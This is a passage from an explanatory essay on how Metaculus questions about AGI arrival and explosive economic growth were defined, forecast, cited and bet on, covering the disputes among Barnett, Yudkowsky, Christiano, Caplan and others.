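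Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff speed by whether there are smaller AI failures to learn from, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether people are alarmed, whether many developers are competitive, and how strange the world has become. These criteria are closer to what worries people about a fast takeoff, but they would make terrible Metaculus questions. Kokotajlo more or less accepts this, and would rather sharpen a relevant definition than use a precise one that misses the point. Keeping GDP seems reasonable for a forecasting site, as long as nobody treats it as an early warning of danger.

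In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a bleaker objection. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so the four-year doubling would never happen. Yudkowsky thinks regulation will keep moderately powerful AI from transforming the economy. For example, if bureaucracy causes most of the delay in getting a vaccine to the public, an AI that designs one in an hour instead of a day hardly helps. He thinks an AI strong enough to get around the bureaucracy would also be strong enough to end the world.

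Christiano argues that an AI slightly less powerful than the most dangerous systems should have almost as large an effect, so extreme growth should start before those systems exist. Yudkowsky counters that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but nothing like 10% of humanity's impact. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers try to make every model useful, so AI's economic effects should arrive more smoothly. Yudkowsky says this explains why AI might go differently but gives no positive reason to think it will.

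Forecasts can't do much to settle this argument. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to resolve the questions or reward the forecasters who predicted the outcome. The energy question has the same problem, because someone would have to survive a takeover to measure its effect on energy use.

Output itself is also hard to measure. To remove inflation, statisticians compare what people spend with the price of a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket, by value, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. A basket that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same spending counts as 82% more output. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50, and measured output rises by about 100%. The Affected goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case, but measured growth is only about 18 percentage points higher, because the other half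 of the basket still costs $50.

Real statistics are less rigid than this, because statisticians update the basket as people's spending changes. Measured output would soar if people kept spending half their money on the cheap goods and bought vastly more of them, but not if they spent the savings on things AI can't make cheaper, such as land. Slow measured growth would arguably be correct in that second case, since people would still be short of what they most wanted. Even so, AI could have changed the world enormously without the economy coming near 130% of its previous peak.

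### Betting on the threshold

Barnett has also bet money on the 130% threshold. The economist Bryan Caplan, who took the other side of one of the bets, gives the terms in his blog post *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins the first bet, against Ted Sanders, if either world output or primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Sanders then owes Barnett whatever $4,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund in July 2023 is worth. Otherwise, Barnett owes Sanders the value of $1,000 invested on the same day.

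The bet with Caplan has the same deadline and odds, with stakes of $2,000 against $500, but it leaves out energy. Barnett could therefore win the first bet and lose the second if an AI takeover wrecked the economy, although death cancels the Caplan bet. Both bets use stocks because, as Caplan notes, $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right.

At four-to-one odds, Barnett profits on average if his chance of winning is above 20%. Sanders's estimate is far below that. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) define transformative AGI as roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They argue that reaching it requires many separate steps, and that the chance of completing them all by 2043 is below 1%.

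In a passage Caplan quotes, Barnett argues that developers can copy software cheaply and companies can build computers much faster than people can raise children. A workforce of AIs could therefore expand very quickly until it reached physical limits, unless governments deliberately slowed it down. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks first, above all political ones, and doubts that output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. Barnett needs only 30% growth to win the bet, but such permit delays would be an obstacle to that too.

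Other people have since changed the threshold to suit their own disagreements. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others made in August 2026 on whether US output per person will grow by 15% in a year by the end of 2033. They also bet at four to one and measure growth from the previous peak, expressly to exclude a rebound from recession. Because they use quarterly figures, the peak has to be at least a year old. Otherwise, each quarter of fast growth would raise the level against which the next is measured. They also specified that "per person" counts only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

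A later bet by Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, avoids several of the objections to GDP. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Output includes production that official statistics miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. The drawback is that Caplan has to judge what output "conceptually" was. The upper threshold can also be reached without a single year of extreme growth, since 7.2% a year for two decades would be enough.

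Barnett, too, tried a broader measure in November 2023, when he and Will Aldred opened a Metaculus question on the arrival of "transformative AI", which Longterm Wiki summarizes as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. This avoids the problem of measuring output, but it's harder to tell when decades of progress have happened in a few years than when a number has passed 130. In February 2026, the median forecast from 169 forecasters was May 2040, more than 19 years before the median for the 130% threshold on the same page.

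## How the forecasts were used, and what they can support

Most people who cite these questions want a date for AGI. Others have borrowed the criteria for forecasts and bets of their own.

### Quoting the medians

In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) reported that the Metaculus forecast for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. The date almost certainly came from the weak AI question, since the median on the general AI question was in the 2040s. Leong admitted in a footnote that the criteria weren't quite what people mean by AGI, but thought a system that met them would have immense implications. A commenter replied that AI could already almost do the four tasks in the criteria, and that a system able to do all four still couldn't automate all human work.

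A week later, Gaensbauer (2022) asked in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* which dates people were alarmed about. One reply gave Metaculus medians of 2032 for the weak AI question and 2045 for the general AI question, again with a warning about the criteria. Anyone quoting "the Metaculus date for AGI" that month could have meant either one.

*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, linked the large shift in the weak AI forecast to three recent advances: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper on getting better models from the same computing power. Alexander found it odd that these had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to 10, when the previous decade had produced four or five advances just as exciting. He also worried about an information cascade, in which people copy each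 other's conclusions without adding evidence. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon.

The median could also have dropped without anyone changing their mind, if new forecasters with shorter timelines had joined. A commenter on Leong's post counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier. Metaculus gives recent forecasts so much weight that, if none of the original 284 had updated, the 70 newcomers would have accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total.

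People kept citing the forecasts as the predicted dates moved earlier. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded the weak AI median all year as a doomsday date, on the grounds that many people who follow it expect AGI to destroy humanity soon after it arrives. In March 2023, Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, wondered whether the latest medians were the "fire alarm" for AGI that Yudkowsky had said didn't exist. A commenter there fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found that the date was getting closer by 16 years per year, a trend that implied AGI would arrive on October 31, 2023.

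### The spring 2022 dispute

Yudkowsky thought the forecasters should have seen these changes coming. On 18 April 2022, he wrote that he was watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier. He also wondered whether predicting where the Metaculus forecast would be in three years might give a saner estimate than the current forecast. In May, DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The weak AI median fell sharply again, but Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't update off this".

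His complaint rests on a rule of probability. Let P₀ be the probability you give today to AGI arriving by 2040, and P₁ the probability you will give next year. Then

P₀ = E(P₁),

where E is the average over everything you might learn in between. If you expect to raise your probability, you should raise it now. The rule covers probabilities rather than median dates, but a crowd that keeps moving the same way for foreseeable reasons is probably making a mistake.

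Metaculus already had a question much like the one Yudkowsky imagined. In *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), participants predicted when the site's best forecasters, as of July 2022, would expect AGI, probably as the weak AI question defined it. The 81 participants had a median of May 2035 (May 2031 – October 2040), and the answer was June 2030. Their median was almost five years too late, which is a single piece of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

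*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), posted on 20 May, compared Yudkowsky to a pundit who always says that a recession is coming but never when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that a track record needs numerical forecasts, registered in advance, on events clear enough to judge, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had no such record on AGI. He had said only that his behavior seemed to imply a median "well before 2050", and that he avoided naming years because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that practice improves stated probabilities, and that anyone who thinks Metaculus is wrong can enter a better distribution on the question page in a few minutes.

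Yudkowsky answered that his April remark had implied that the Metaculus median would move again within three years. It had moved within a month, so he claimed "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the remark anyway.

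A commenter called artifex raised another objection. The general AI median is so volatile that predicting it will move takes no insight into AI. Because of this volatility, artifex gave an 80% chance of the median moving at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance of it moving at least five years later. Both happened quickly. The median was 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, 30 July 2043 in September, and 13 March 2038 some time after that.

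Others thought Jotto999 was asking too much. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, but said Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great one, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, which combined methods that researchers had already published. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that people can reasonably think Metaculus is wrong about one very hard question without claiming to beat it in general, as a physicist might on a physics question. That is surely true, but it doesn't justify taking credit for the opinion, as Bensinger mostly conceded. He treated the episode as a very small piece of evidence because Yudkowsky hadn't given a full distribution.

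A scorable forecast can also be a small piece of evidence. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano agreed on one bet, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano at most 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability, this result should double the odds we give to his view relative to Christiano's, at least on this narrow question. If no AI had succeeded, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by only about 10% (0.92/0.84).

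### How far the medians have moved

Posts and copies from the time preserve forecast dates for both questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar's report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, adds two more from the day the tournament closed.

| Date of forecast | Weak AI median | General AI median | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | A commenter on Leong |
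| October 2021 | 2047 | – | The same |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | A reply to Gaensbauer |
| June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 | A commenter on Jotto999 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | The same |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | New Savanna |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
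| October 2025 | – | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The general AI median swung by seven years in the summer of 2022, so quoting it in July would have supported a quite different argument from quoting it in September. Over the longer run, the median date has moved much earlier, from 23 years away in April 2022 to four years away in October 2026. It hardly changed between March 2023 and October 2025, despite rapid progress in AI.

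The weak AI median has moved later since March 2023. It was then around mid-2025, which has passed without a resolution, and it is now more than two years after that. A median is only a 50% forecast, so one miss proves little, and administrators could still decide that some system qualified in time. But this is the closest either series has come to being tested, and the crowd forecast that people were calling a fire alarm seems to have been too early.

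### Borrowed definitions

The tournament that Hadshar describes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran for four months in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts. One question concerned the date of the first "unified AI system" that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
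- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise;
- do well on interview-level APPS problems;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The first three criteria closely follow Barnett's general AI question, and the last comes from the weak AI question and replaces the model car requirement. The wording is so similar that the organizers almost certainly borrowed it. Hadshar notes that the question shares some but not all of the general AI question's criteria, and ranks it as harder than the weak AI question and easier than the general one.

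The tournament's forecasters gave later dates than Metaculus, whose forecasts implied a median between 2028 and 2040. The experts' median was 2046 (with a 90% interval of 2029–2097) and the superforecasters' was 2060 (2035–2120). The groups weren't fully independent of Metaculus. One team argued that it might be wise to defer somewhat to the site because of its "solid track record", but also said that Metaculus was underestimating how hard it is for one system to do several different things.

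The superforecasters' date of 2060 now looks far too late, but nobody can score it yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so it gives no reason to prefer either group's date. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, questions that resolve by 2030 should help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks.

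Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, adapted a different definition in January 2023. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* treats AGI as arriving when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can also consult experts. It says this definition builds on a Metaculus question. That question is most likely Barnett's from July 2022, because the passing rule has the same unusual form. Samotsvety raised the share of human participants that the AI must outrank from 20% to a third, so with five human participants it must outrank two instead of one.

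The eight forecasters gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Their individual median years ranged from 2034 to 2060. By the group's own account, most of the questions behind its public record concern technology or geopolitics and are settled within a year. A forecaster can be very good at those questions and still be unable to predict what AI will do in 20 years.

### Do forecasters answer the label or the criteria?

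A report on climate change said that, according to Metaculus forecasters, AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" would arrive in 2042. When a reader asked how that description followed from the Metaculus question, the report's author replied that this was what they thought AGI meant, and acknowledged that the question's criteria didn't require it.

The mistake would matter less if forecasters made it too. They may see "general AI" in the title and give a date for a machine that can do everything. The median would then be a fair guide to when AGI, as most readers understand it, will arrive, but would poorly predict when the question will resolve. The reader who corrected the report considered this possibility, but expected forecasters to give quite a lot of weight to the exact wording.

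Some forecasters clearly do base their forecasts on the resolution criteria. David Johnston, who forecast on the weak AI question, explained in the Jotto999 thread that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system for both language tasks and games. Gato was such a system, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. His reasoning shows how a model that wasn't especially impressive could reasonably shift the median by years. One of the tournament's teams likewise worried that nobody would treat winning at Montezuma's Revenge as a priority. Johnston also said that he tends to defer somewhat to the community, so even a careful reader may pass on other people's misreadings.

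The tournament also allows a rough test of the climate report's reading, because its organizers later surveyed the participants about AGI under a different definition. The superforecasters who answered had given a median of 2060 for a system that could pass the four tests. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labor, or transform the world as profoundly. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and some answers contradicted each other. Still, the large gap suggests that the superforecasters saw the tests as far easier than full AGI, and that the report's reading could be wrong by decades.

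Some forecasters don't keep to a question's exact wording. Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret its definition "in spirit", because an AI might fail a Turing test long after it had become hugely valuable. On Metaculus, artifex observed that a question with stricter criteria sometimes has an earlier median than one with looser criteria. This could happen because different people forecast on each question, or because some don't read the criteria closely. Regular users probably forecast mostly by the criteria and casual visitors probably rely more on the label, but no published figures show how much weight each group has.

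### Betting against short timelines

Traders on Manifold have used copies of Barnett's Metaculus questions to settle bets. But Metaculus administrators can edit a question's criteria after the bettors have agreed on a price, and the bet may never pay out if nobody stages the two-hour Turing test. When Barnett wanted to bet on AI timelines in April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu wrote their own terms.

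They were responding to a LessWrong post that gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of these would happen by a fixed date:

- AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU;
- a developer trains a model with more than 10³⁰ computing operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion;
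- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, without a calculator;
- AI solves more than 80% of competition-level APPS problems with its first answer;
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 to win $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett expected to lose the second bet, but at those odds he would profit on average if his chance of winning was above 25%.

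Several readers complained that the odds didn't match the disagreement. Helm-Burger's side would profit from the 2030 bet on average only if the chance of at least two of the events happening was above 75%. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by then could reasonably turn that down. Barnett answered that the events fall well short of AGI, so a person with short timelines should give them much more than a 30% chance. As usual with such bets, money was also worth little to people who expected the world to end before they could collect it.

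Within months, a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett, who had relied on other people's statements that the dataset was hard, then looked through it himself and found many simple problems that needed only a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu on 23 December.

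Both conceded years before the first deadline, though Barnett said he hadn't technically lost yet. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of MMLU's 57 tasks. In a retrospective, Barnett called almost all of the predictions poorly reasoned and stood by only the one about the dishwashing robot. This should worry users of the general AI question a little, because it also relies on MMLU and APPS, and Barnett, who wrote it, had misjudged how soon AI would master such tests.

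One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, since he had always seen a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. The failed predictions were good evidence that AI was improving at tests faster than he had expected, and that some of the tests were easier than they looked. They were weaker evidence about that gap, which none of the seven events measured directly. Over about two years, Barnett's median for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition from around 2070 to 2047.
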